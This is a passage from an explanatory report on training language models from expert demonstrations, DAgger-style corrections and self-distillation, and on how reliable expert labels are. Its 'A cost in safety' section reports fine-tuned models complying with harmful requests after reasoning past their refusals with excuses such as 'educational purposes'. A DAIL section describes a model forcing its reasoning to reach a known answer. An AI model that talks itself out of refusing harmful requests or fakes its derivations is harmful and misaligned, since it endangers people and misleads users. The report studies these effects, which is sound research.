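| 80 (one pass) | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 tokens |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 tokens |

Outside mathematics, performance fell sharply before it recovered and rose above its starting point. A developer who stopped after 20 steps would have concluded that the training hurt performance, and one who stopped after 80 would have seen only a small part of the benefit.

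One explanation, suggested by the length of the answers, is that the model learned to write at length before it learned to make progress. After 40 training steps, it tried a geometry problem and reached an equation it couldn't solve. It recognised several times that it was stuck, but never changed its approach and ran out of space. After 640 steps, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, found that a second method gave a different result, and corrected the mistake. Some of the early fall probably reflects unfinished answers more than lost knowledge, since the tests cut answers off at 32,768 tokens.

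Longer training doesn't always help. Under the most aggressive schedule, with 16 passes and large parameter changes throughout, the AIME24 score peaked at 56.7% and then fell to 37.0%. Some abilities also declined and never recovered. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved from 74.5% to 92.9% on a mathematics test, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%.

Ren and colleagues also asked whether the benefit came from repetition or simply from more steps. They compared three schedules of 640 steps each.

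| Different examples | Examples per step | Passes | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% |

The schedules with 32 examples per step processed the same total number of solutions, so they can be compared fairly. Training on 2,500 solutions eight times worked much better than training on 20,000 once. The schedule with 256 examples per step did best, but it processed eight times as many solutions, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

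This is encouraging for a firm with only 1,000 repairs, although training on a small dataset can also make a model worse. Ren and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which training on a limited number of long solutions made models wordier and less accurate at mathematics, and performance recovered only with more data.

### Which demonstrations transfer

To find out what the model was learning from the solutions, Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples. These are the final scores for Qwen3-14B. (They give its original GPQA-Diamond score as 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% in the one above.)

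| Training examples | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems with short solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

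Every problem still had a correct, step-by-step solution after the long reasoning was removed, but almost all the gain on AIME24 disappeared. The model followed instructions slightly better without the long reasoning, so it isn't the best training for every purpose.

The human-written solutions made the model worse at everything in the table. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' quality, since many were terse or skipped steps. But the comparison also changed who wrote the solutions, and a model may learn more easily from another model's text than from a person's. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Chandra and colleagues in which solutions paraphrased by a language model could work better than manually written ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors. Either explanation is a reason to consider rewriting experts' finished work for the learner before training on it.

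The most surprising result comes from the arithmetic game, Countdown, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. Countdown involves no geometry or algebra, but training on its solutions raised the model's AIME24 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. The model must already have known the mathematics it used. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned a procedure for breaking a problem into parts, abandoning dead ends and checking results. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that shuffling the steps of a solution did far more harm than corrupting most of its numbers.

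However, Yu and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. Accuracy peaked at longer lengths for harder tasks and at shorter lengths for more capable models.

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with RL on the same mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. It reached at most 19.7% on AIME24, compared with 66.0% for SFT. This shows that which method does better depends on the demonstrations. It doesn't establish the reverse of the claim in Chu and colleagues' title, because SFT used a larger model's solutions and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

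### Why the same examples help one model and not another

Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the mathematics solutions with long reasoning. Larger models gained more. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropped from 58.9% to 56.2% on a mathematics test and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, but improved from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam.

The small model copied the length of the solutions but used it poorly. Its answers to the science questions still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training, three times as long as the 14-billion-parameter model's. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its length limit. The larger model checked each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and stopped.

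The researchers also compared the probabilities the two trained models gave to each token in 11 of the training solutions. The larger model's advantage was concentrated on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often come where the reasoning changes direction. The smaller model could predict much of the calculation but was worse at predicting when to reconsider. The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show that predicting these words well causes better reasoning.

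A model's size is only a rough guide to whether it can benefit from demonstrations. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out weaker at mathematics, and the Countdown solutions raised its AIME24 score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Learning how to search and check is of little use to a model that lacks the knowledge to recognise a promising step. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these experiments how much further the benefit grows with size.

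### A cost in safety

The mathematics solutions also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave 300 such requests to Qwen3-14B and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

| Training examples | Harmful requests fulfilled | Answers whose reasoning made excuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics without long reasoning | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

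The datasets with and without long reasoning contained the same problems and final solutions, so the reasoning accounts for most of the increase. The original model often refused briefly. After training on long reasoning, it typically mentioned the danger, wrote that the request might be for "educational purposes", and then complied. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to continue past obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse. This is still a hypothesis, because they measured the excuses by searching for certain phrases and did not examine the model's internal workings. The models also hadn't yet been trained as assistants, so the figures may not apply to finished products.

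If the hypothesis is right, a useful habit can spread to cases where it does harm. A model trained on the statisticians' repairs might find some way to estimate the effect of tutoring even when the data can't settle the question. To help prevent this, the firm could include examples in which the statistician considered several analyses and then declined to draw a conclusion.

### Examples that models fail to learn

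Transfer is impossible if the model doesn't learn the examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on their own training data after the loss had stopped falling. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response and several plausible but wrong alternatives, and had the model answer it repeatedly. If the model chose the original response less than 20% of the time, they counted the example as unlearned. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

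That figure depends on the test. A model trained to write an answer may fail to pick the same answer from a list, and one that picks it may still be unable to write it. But the failures persisted when the researchers repeated the test. They identified five causes and tried a remedy for each:

| Cause | Remedy they tried |
|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge that the example takes for granted | More pretraining on background material |
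| The example contradicts something the model confidently believes | More pretraining on reliable sources |
| Two examples contradict each other | Remove the wrong one, or keep the two in separate batches |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat what the model is forgetting |
| A rare or complex pattern gets too little training | Continue until performance on held-back examples stops improving |

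For expert work, missing knowledge is the most serious cause. For each gap, Xue and colleagues collected about 20 documents that explained the concepts involved but left out the training examples. They continued pretraining the models on these documents, mixed with general text, and then repeated the fine-tuning. The table shows what share of the material the models learned.

| Field | 2 passes of fine-tuning | 10 passes | Background reading, then fine-tuning |
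|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.3% | 66.8% | 82.1% |
| Law | 62.5% | 63.8% | 80.5% |
| Finance | 63.8% | 65.4% | 81.7% |

Repetition helped greatly in Ren and colleagues' experiments but hardly at all here, probably because their models had already learned the mathematics and needed practice using it, whereas these models lacked the facts. If a model hasn't learned how self-selection distorts a comparison, the firm should probably give it textbook chapters on the subject before the repairs. Even with the background reading, these models failed to learn almost a fifth of the material.

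Contradictions are harder to handle in judgment tasks. Xue and colleagues had other language models decide which of two conflicting examples was wrong. If two statisticians disagree about which pupils to compare, that method would let a model settle a question that the experts are supposed to be teaching it to answer.

### Evidence outside mathematics and code

Some evidence comes from other subjects, but mostly from questions with known answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares SFT with RL that rewards correct answers, using three models. RL's average lead was 17 points in school mathematics but only 4 in medical reasoning, not much more than the margin of error. Imitation may therefore be at less of a disadvantage in medicine. But the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so the comparison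 provides little evidence about transfer.

Ren and colleagues' science results do show transfer to another subject, though again to questions with a correct option. Their test closest to judgment is AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. A separate model trained to predict people's preferences scored the answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.53 before training, 1.42 after training on mathematics with long reasoning, and 2.11 after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. This test therefore doesn't show that long reasoning improves judgment. Such a score can also reward style over substance, as human raters did with the imitations of ChatGPT.

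None of these experiments tested whether demonstrations of judgment in one field, such as school tutoring, improve judgment in another, such as hospital treatment. Another reason for caution is that Ren and colleagues could discard every solution with a wrong answer, which gave them more than 20,000 sound examples with little effort. A firm with 1,000 repaired analyses can't filter them this way and has to rely on other statisticians to find the bad ones.

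### Conditions for transfer

The following conditions have support from tasks with checkable answers. For judgment, they are reasonable guesses.

- The model already knows the concepts that the demonstrations rely on. Xue and colleagues found that background reading helped far more than repeating the examples.
- The model is capable enough to use the procedure. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the same solutions improved a 14-billion-parameter model's science answers and worsened a 1.7-billion-parameter model's.
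- The demonstrations include the reasoning, with its checks and changes of direction. Without it, the AIME24 score was 17.0% instead of 66.0%.
- The solutions are complete and sound. Short solutions by people, often with missing steps, lowered scores even in mathematics, although their unfamiliar style may have contributed.
- The instructions vary. Lin, Sang and colleagues found that fixed instructions caused much of SFT's apparent failure to generalise.
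- Training continues past the early fall in performance but stops before overtraining. Qwen3-14B's science score fell to 29.3% before it rose to 63.4%.
- The examples don't contradict one another. Xue and colleagues improved accuracy by two to three points when they removed or separated conflicting examples.

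## What do experts leave out, and what do their corrections add?

Demonstrations teach more when they include the reasoning, but experts can't always supply it. Years of practice make much of their work automatic, so they skip steps without noticing. They leave out other steps on purpose, because a human reader would find them obvious. Corrections make up for some of this, since they show how the expert fixes a mistake the learner has made.

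### Knowledge that experts can't easily state

In *The Tacit Dimension* (2009, first published in 1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi suggests how it arises. When he looks at his finger, he also sees the things around it from the corner of his eye. He doesn't attend to them, but they help make the finger look real. A statistician considering whether the tutoring worked may similarly rely on a clue, such as the group that joined looking oddly small for a free programme. If she never attends to that clue, she won't write it down.

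Researchers have measured how much experts omit using cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods that draw out the decisions behind a skilled performance. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) asked three surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible while teaching a colonoscopy to trainees, and filmed the sessions. They then questioned each surgeon about the recording and turned the answers into a checklist of 26 steps and 16 decisions, such as how hard it is safe to push. Finally, they checked the recordings to see how much of the list each surgeon had covered.

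| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known as outstanding teachers, but even the most thorough left out more than half of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues explain that practice turns factual knowledge into skill that experts use without conscious attention.

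The checklist came from the same three surgeons, and a single interviewer compiled it. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three additional surgeons helped establish the full list of steps for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. The three experts who taught the operation omitted an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, although the list contained only five decisions. Interview questions raised the share of all steps that the experts described from 44% to 66%.

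These are small studies of work done by hand, and statisticians may leave out less because much of their work is already in words. But recognising a bad comparison can also become automatic, and a statistician who sees at once that the tutoring groups differ may not be able to list what she checked.

### Why copying an expert's solution can make a model worse

Mathematicians, by contrast, leave out steps because they write for other mathematicians. A phrase such as "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" skips a calculation the reader can do. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, argue that imitating such solutions harms a model that has already learned to reason at length, because it teaches the model to skip intermediate steps it needs to reach the right answer. In their tests, fine-tuning on expert solutions made a model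 worse. Ren and colleagues' models also got worse after training on short solutions written by people.

Expert solutions would be most useful on problems that the model can't solve. RL doesn't help with these, because when every attempt fails, all attempts get the same score and training can't favour one over another. Expert solutions are also expensive, at up to \$1,000 or more each. Mendes and colleagues therefore developed a two-stage method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), for learning from a small number of solutions without copying them directly.

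In the first stage, a frozen copy of the model receives each problem and the expert's solution, then rewrites the solution in its own manner. Its instructions are to work through the problem as if for the first time, without citing the solution or taking any of its results as given. In one geometry problem, the expert stated without proof that an angle was acute, and the rewritten version proved it. For one model, the rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

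In models with a long chain of thought, the copy given the reference solution kept mentioning it, and seldom checked its work because it already had the answer. Mendes and colleagues therefore added a step in which two versions of the model write together. The version without the solution proposes each token. The version with the solution accepts the token if it would give it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise picks one itself. The resulting text follows the expert's approach but still reads like the model's own reasoning. To save computation, they stopped each text after 256 tokens, so these models trained only on the beginnings of solutions.

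The second stage deals with a new problem that the rewriting creates. A writer who knows the answer can force the argument to reach it. If the copy knows that the adjusted tutoring gap is two points, it might do a calculation that gives five and then write "two" anyway. To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues set up another copy that is especially prone to it. This copy sees the final answer and a list of intermediate results, but none of the reasoning that connects them. Training moves the model towards the copy that saw the whole solution and away from the copy that saw only results. At each token, the loss is

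$$D_{\text{KL}}(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{T}) \;-\; \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{NR})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $M_\theta$ is the model in training, $M_T$ is the copy with the full solution, $M_{NR}$ is the copy with only the results, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. If training could set the probabilities at one position freely, the loss would be lowest when

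$$M_\theta(t) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{M_T(t)}{M_{NR}(t)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose the next token can either start a calculation or jump to the result. The copy with the full solution gives each option 50%, while the copy with only the results gives the calculation 10% and the jump 90%. The formula then gives the calculation 56% and the jump 44%. The shift is small, but it applies at every token.

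### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 past AIME problems, each of which the model had failed 32 times in a row. The solutions came from a wiki where mathematics enthusiasts post their work. The table shows the results on three sets of new problems.

| Test | Right on one attempt, before | After | Right at least once in 128, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
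| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

DAIL's training let the model solve more problems when given 128 attempts but didn't make a single attempt more reliable. RL on more than 40,000 other problems did the opposite, raising the single-attempt score on the AIME problems to 12.0% and lowering the 128-attempt score to 41.7%. DAIL's gain is useful mainly where a program can pick out a correct answer from the 128 attempts.

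The evidence that the second stage matters is suggestive. Removing the push away from the results-only copy lowered the 128-attempt score on BeyondAIME from 46.0% to 44.0%. Mendes and colleagues also report that ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than DAIL on the 417 training problems but lower on new ones, as we would expect if fine-tuning taught shortcuts that work only on familiar problems.

Two larger Qwen3 models were trained on 669 Olympiad problems with proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. RL that checks final answers can't use these problems because a proof has no final answer. After training, the models did about as well as before with half as many reasoning tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the share of GPQA-Diamond science questions answered correctly at least once in 128 attempts also rose, from 93.4% to 96.0%. This gain means little because the questions are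 multiple-choice, and random guessing would almost always hit the right option within 128 attempts. The single-attempt score barely changed, from 55.1% to 54.7%.

The experiment closest to judgment used HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, and another model graded the answers. The copy saw the expert's answer and the grading rubric, but the trained model's total score stayed at 0.16. The trained model communicated slightly better and considered context more, but it followed instructions less well.

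DAIL also made one weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worse at mathematics. A model can expand an expert's solution only if the model can follow that solution. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, looked for the point where a small model stops following an expert's solution. After each step, they had the model try several times to finish the problem alone. Its success rate typically rose over the first few steps and then dropped. They kept the expert's steps up to the drop, let the model write the rest, and discarded the result if the final answer was wrong.

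The table shows average scores on seven tests after training on solutions to 5,383 problems. The "expert" was a larger AI model.

| Model size | No training | Copying whole solutions | Copying up to the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 27.9% | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 44.4% | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| 3 billion | 50.4% | 43.7% | 51.5% |

Adapting the solutions prevented the damage but added at most about a point. Models this small may have had little to gain from these solutions.

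### Reconstructing reasons from actions alone

Some experts record what they did but not why. STaR, a method Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, offered a way for a model to fill in the missing reasoning. The model attempts each problem and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it fails, it gets the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. Mendes and colleagues note that this worked on fairly easy questions but lowered performance on their harder problems, because the model couldn't construct a valid argument even when given the answer.

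Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, add a test of whether the reasoning helps. Their main experts are programs that play poker almost perfectly but never explain a move. The model sees a situation and a rough description of the program's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It then writes eight possible explanations. The score of explanation $z$ is

$$\Delta(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

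where $x$ is the situation and $y$ is the expert's action. Suppose a model would choose the statistician's comparison 5% of the time unaided and 40% of the time after reading an explanation. The score is then $\log 8$, or about 2.1. An explanation that makes the comparison less likely has a negative score. LeAct keeps the two best explanations with positive scores and trains the model to write the explanation followed by the expert's action. The improved model then writes new explanations for another round.

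The table compares LeAct with two alternatives on an 8-billion-parameter model. The poker columns show the KL divergence from the expert program's choices, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of a simulated cube-stacking task the model completed.

| Training | Simplified poker, unseen card ranks | Flop Hold'em, unseen situations | Cube stacking, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert actions without reasoning | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 39.8% |
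| The model's own attempts closest to the expert | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 43.6% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 57.8% |

The model played worse when Yang, Shi and colleagues chose explanations at random instead of by score, so the selection matters. Transfer was still limited, as the model was about 19 times further from the expert program on card ranks it hadn't seen than on familiar ones.

An explanation can also score well by giving away the answer. To prevent this, the researchers hid the program's exact probabilities from the writer, and explanations that included those numbers anyway didn't score higher on average. The risk is greater with written judgment. "The right comparison is between pupils with similar earlier scores" would make the statistician's choice very likely, but it explains nothing. "This firm always adjusts for earlier scores" would do almost as well, but it would teach a bad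 rule. The method finds reasons that lead the model to the expert's action, and these may differ from the expert's own reasons.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

In a demonstration, the expert handles a case from the start, whether or not the learner would have had trouble with it. If a model already handles 80% of analyses soundly, only about 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen demonstrations cover cases it would get wrong, while all of 1,000 corrections of its flawed drafts do. But someone has to find those drafts, and if one in five is flawed, that means reading about 5,000.

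DAgger, the method that rescued the model in Bagnell's driving game, turns this into a procedure:

1. Train a first model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model do the task, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best on a validation test.

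*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job in step 3 as saying whether she agrees with what the learner did and, if not, what it should have done. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take over some of the time in early rounds, because a poor first model gets into situations that later versions never will.

Step 4 is what makes the guarantee possible. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be how often model $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in the situations that the $i$-th model got into. After $N$ rounds,

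$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

The first inequality holds because the best round can't be worse than the average round. The second holds because each model is retrained on all the situations collected so far. On average, models trained this way do nearly as well as the single model that would have done best on all the situations collected, whose error is $\epsilon_N$. The shortfall $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. So at least one of the models makes few errors in the situations its own actions lead to, which recordings of the expert can't guarantee.

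With enough rounds, the shortfall adds only a constant to the cost of the whole task. Ross and colleagues' bound on the total cost $J$ is then

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^\star) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the expert, $T$ is the number of steps, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action could add to the expert's total cost. If the task becomes twice as long, the middle term doubles, whereas the $T^2\epsilon$ bound for plain imitation quadruples. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the proof assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss that neural networks don't have. For language models, the result is therefore a guide and not a guarantee.

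The benefit depends on $u$. If the model drops the wrong pupils but still has the original file, the statistician can put them back at the next step. If it has already emailed its conclusion to the district, she can't undo the damage, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. Learning what to do after a mistake then helps little. The bound also measures the learner against the expert, so it gives no reason to expect the learner to outperform her.

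The firm's 1,000 repairs resemble DAgger's data, but ordinary fine-tuning loses much of the resemblance. In DAgger, the expert says what to do from the point the learner has reached, for example halfway through an analysis that has already dropped the wrong pupils. Fine-tuning on the finished repair trains the model on an analysis that never went wrong. The firm could keep more of the information in the repairs by cutting each draft at its first serious mistake and training the model on what the statistician would write next. It would also need new repairs after each round of training, because the retrained model will make different mistakes.

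A repair also shows a contrast. Suppose the firm trains the model to make the repair $y'$ more likely relative to the draft $y$. The quantity that training raises is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Both logs are sums over tokens. Before the first change, the two versions have the same tokens in the same context, so those terms cancel. If the first 100 words only restate the district's question, they have no effect, and training starts at the word where the statistician departed from the draft. A demonstration alone doesn't show where she departed from the draft, so SFT would train on all 100 words. But the contrast also includes every change she made to wording or layout, and nothing marks those as less important.

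### Corrections without an expert at every step

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about thousands of situations. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) adapts DAgger to models that write text one token at a time, and replaces the expert with another model. Mendes and colleagues describe a later version called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and a stronger teacher model supervises it. The developers of the best models have no stronger model to use as the teacher.

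Several groups proposed a way round this in 2026, including Shenfeld and colleagues with self-distillation fine-tuning. The teacher is the same model as the student, but with an expert's demonstration in its prompt. In the tutoring case, suppose the student starts to write that pupils who joined scored eight points higher. The teacher, with the statistician's repair in its prompt, gives that sentence a low probability, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. One repair can therefore guide any number of new drafts, at whatever point each goes wrong. However, Mendes and colleagues tried a similar version of DAIL and found it learned extremely slowly. They suspect the problems they used were too hard for it.

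Another approach is to rely on the expert only as much as necessary. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, have the model attempt a problem several times. If $\zeta$ is the share of correct attempts, the weight of the expert's solution in training is

$$W = W_{\min} + (1-\zeta)(W_{\max} - W_{\min})$$

RASFT gives the expert's solution full weight on problems the model always fails and minimum weight on problems it always solves. The model also trains on its own correct attempts. On six mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 13.5% after ordinary SFT and 27.7% after RASFT. It still averaged 25.5% when the researchers turned off the adaptive weighting, so the weighting accounts for only about two points of the gain. That smaller difference suggests that an expert's solution helps more on problems the learner struggles with.

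Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, cite research finding that students benefit from trying a problem before they see an explanation. Too little help leaves students stuck, but too much encourages shallow work, so the method reveals the expert's solution piece by piece. If all the model's attempts fail, the next round reveals one more piece, and if any succeeds, it reveals one fewer. When a hint leads to a better answer than any unaided attempt, the model is trained to give that answer to the original question without the hint. This way, it learns from its own words and doesn't come to depend on help.

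Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time unaided and 20% of the time with a hint. Sixteen unaided attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one success ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). Giving a hint on eight of the sixteen raises that chance to 85% ($1 - 0.99^8 \times 0.8^8$). A checker is still needed to recognise a good answer. RASFT and Phan and colleagues' method both rely on automatic checks, but the tutoring analysis has none.

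### What a fix doesn't reveal

The statistician's repair shows that she changed the comparison and lowered the estimate from eight points to two. It doesn't show why, and several rules would have led to the same repair:

- Compare groups that were alike before the programme, because pupils chose whether to join.
- Always adjust for test scores if any are available.
- Give clients the more cautious of two estimates.

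A model that learned any one of these rules would predict this repair equally well. The rules give different answers when a district assigns places by lottery, or when the only scores come from halfway through the programme. If the statistician added one sentence explaining that the pupils who joined had chosen to and were already ahead, that would favour the first rule over the other two. Without that explanation, the dataset needs enough varied repairs to rule out the other two.

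The parts she left alone are just as ambiguous. Suppose the draft also had a chart with a misleading scale and ignored pupils who moved away during the year. She may have noticed the chart and decided it wasn't worth her time, but missed the absent pupils. Both flaws remain in the finished repair, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them as expert work. The repair doesn't show which parts she approved and which she tolerated or overlooked.

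Written reasons should help, and Mendes and colleagues' results contain an indirect test. Their model's 128-attempt score on BeyondAIME fell from 41.0% to 38.1% when they trained it to imitate the copy that was given only the expert's results, and rose to 44.0% when they trained it to imitate the copy that was given the full solution. The difference is only about six problems in a hundred, and a mathematical derivation isn't the same as a reason for a judgment, but it suggests that recording more than the outcome helps.

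The firm could test this by training four copies of a model on the same 1,000 repairs. The first would see only the drafts and repairs. The second would also see the statisticians' reasons, and the third would instead see reasons that a model had reconstructed, as in LeAct. The fourth would see the statisticians' reasons shuffled among the cases, to control for the extra text. If the second copy did no better than the fourth on new cases, any gain over the first would not be due to the content of the reasons.

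Critique fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, goes further and trains the model to write the criticism itself. Given the tutoring draft, the model would have to explain that the pupils who joined were already ahead. This trains it to find the flaw, which training on the finished repair doesn't require. But a fix alone doesn't include a criticism, so someone has to write one.

For each repair, the firm could ask the statistician to note why she made the main change, what fact would have led her to leave the draft alone, and which flaws she saw but didn't fix. The surgical studies suggest that her notes will be incomplete. Interviews would recover more, but Sullivan and colleagues estimate that analysing the colonoscopy took about 30 hours, so the firm would have time for interviews on only a small sample of repairs. The best candidates for interviews are repairs where two statisticians made different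 changes to the same draft, because the firm can ask each why she didn't do what the other did.

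## How reliable are experts' answers and labels?

If two statisticians correct the same draft in different ways, at least one of them may be wrong. The same is true if they give it different labels, which are recorded verdicts such as "sound" or "flawed". Developers train and test models on experts' answers and labels, so experts' error rates affect what a model learns and how good it appears to be.

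### Doctors reading the same photographs

The reliability of experts' labels is easy to study in medical imaging because several specialists can look at the same picture. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every image they disagreed about until they agreed. By this consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same images.

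| Graders | Share of the 210 cases they found |
|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists | 74% to 82% |
| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 75% to 76% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% |

The retina specialists' majority vote missed 25 cases, including 22 in which it found no disease. It still matched the final grade on 94% of the photographs, because most showed healthy eyes. These figures may also overstate the specialists' accuracy, because they set the standard themselves.

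### Experts judging answers and finished work

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), the larger set of science questions that includes GPQA-Diamond, compares experts' answers with an answer key. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they later recognised. Both experts' errors and faulty questions contribute to the shortfall.

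Most professional work has no answer key, so researchers measure whether experts agree with one another. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks such as financial analyses and legal memos from 44 occupations. Professionals from each occupation compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had made it, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time.

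The 70.8% agreement rate includes half credit for cases where one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who chose among "better", "worse" and "tie" at random would score 56%, so 70.8% is fairly modest. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so it will probably fall as models improve.

Other studies of professional judgment also find limited agreement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts marked answers to business questions. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who had practiced applying the same standard over several rounds rated how well people resolved conflicts and managed projects in conversation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked 52 AI specialists which tasks AI could already automate and how much human involvement each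 task needed.

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking business answers | Pairs of marks within ten percentage points | 46.7% |
| Rating conversation skills | Cohen's kappa | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Rating automation and human involvement | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.54 and 0.51 |

Kappa and alpha correct for agreement that would happen by chance. If experts agree on a share $p_o$ of cases and chance alone would produce $p_e$, then

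$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose 80% of answers meet a criterion. A grader who marks every answer as meeting it, without reading any, is right 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

HealthBench, the set of healthcare questions, uses another measure, macro-F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro-F1 scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and gives them equal weight. The careless grader would get only 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 grades by physicians for 29,511 answers in HealthBench, roughly two per answer. HealthBench's developers found that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

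Experts agree far more when the question is narrow. For *MKA* (2026), three people checked models' work on 50 professional tasks against pass-or-fail criteria, and pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time. The agreement measure was adapted from GDPval, where raters instead judged which of two pieces of work was better. Someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Even consistent graders can be wrong, and in the legal study described earlier, rubric scores were a poor guide to quality.

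### Wrong answers in expert-written exams

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions for testing AI models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, each with a short answer that a program can check. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), who created the exam, state in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the chemistry and biology answers against published research. For example, it objected to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth. The official answer was oganesson, but people have made only five atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

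Later reviews include a physics check in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) and a review of the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Reviewers | Questions | Finding |
|---|---|---|
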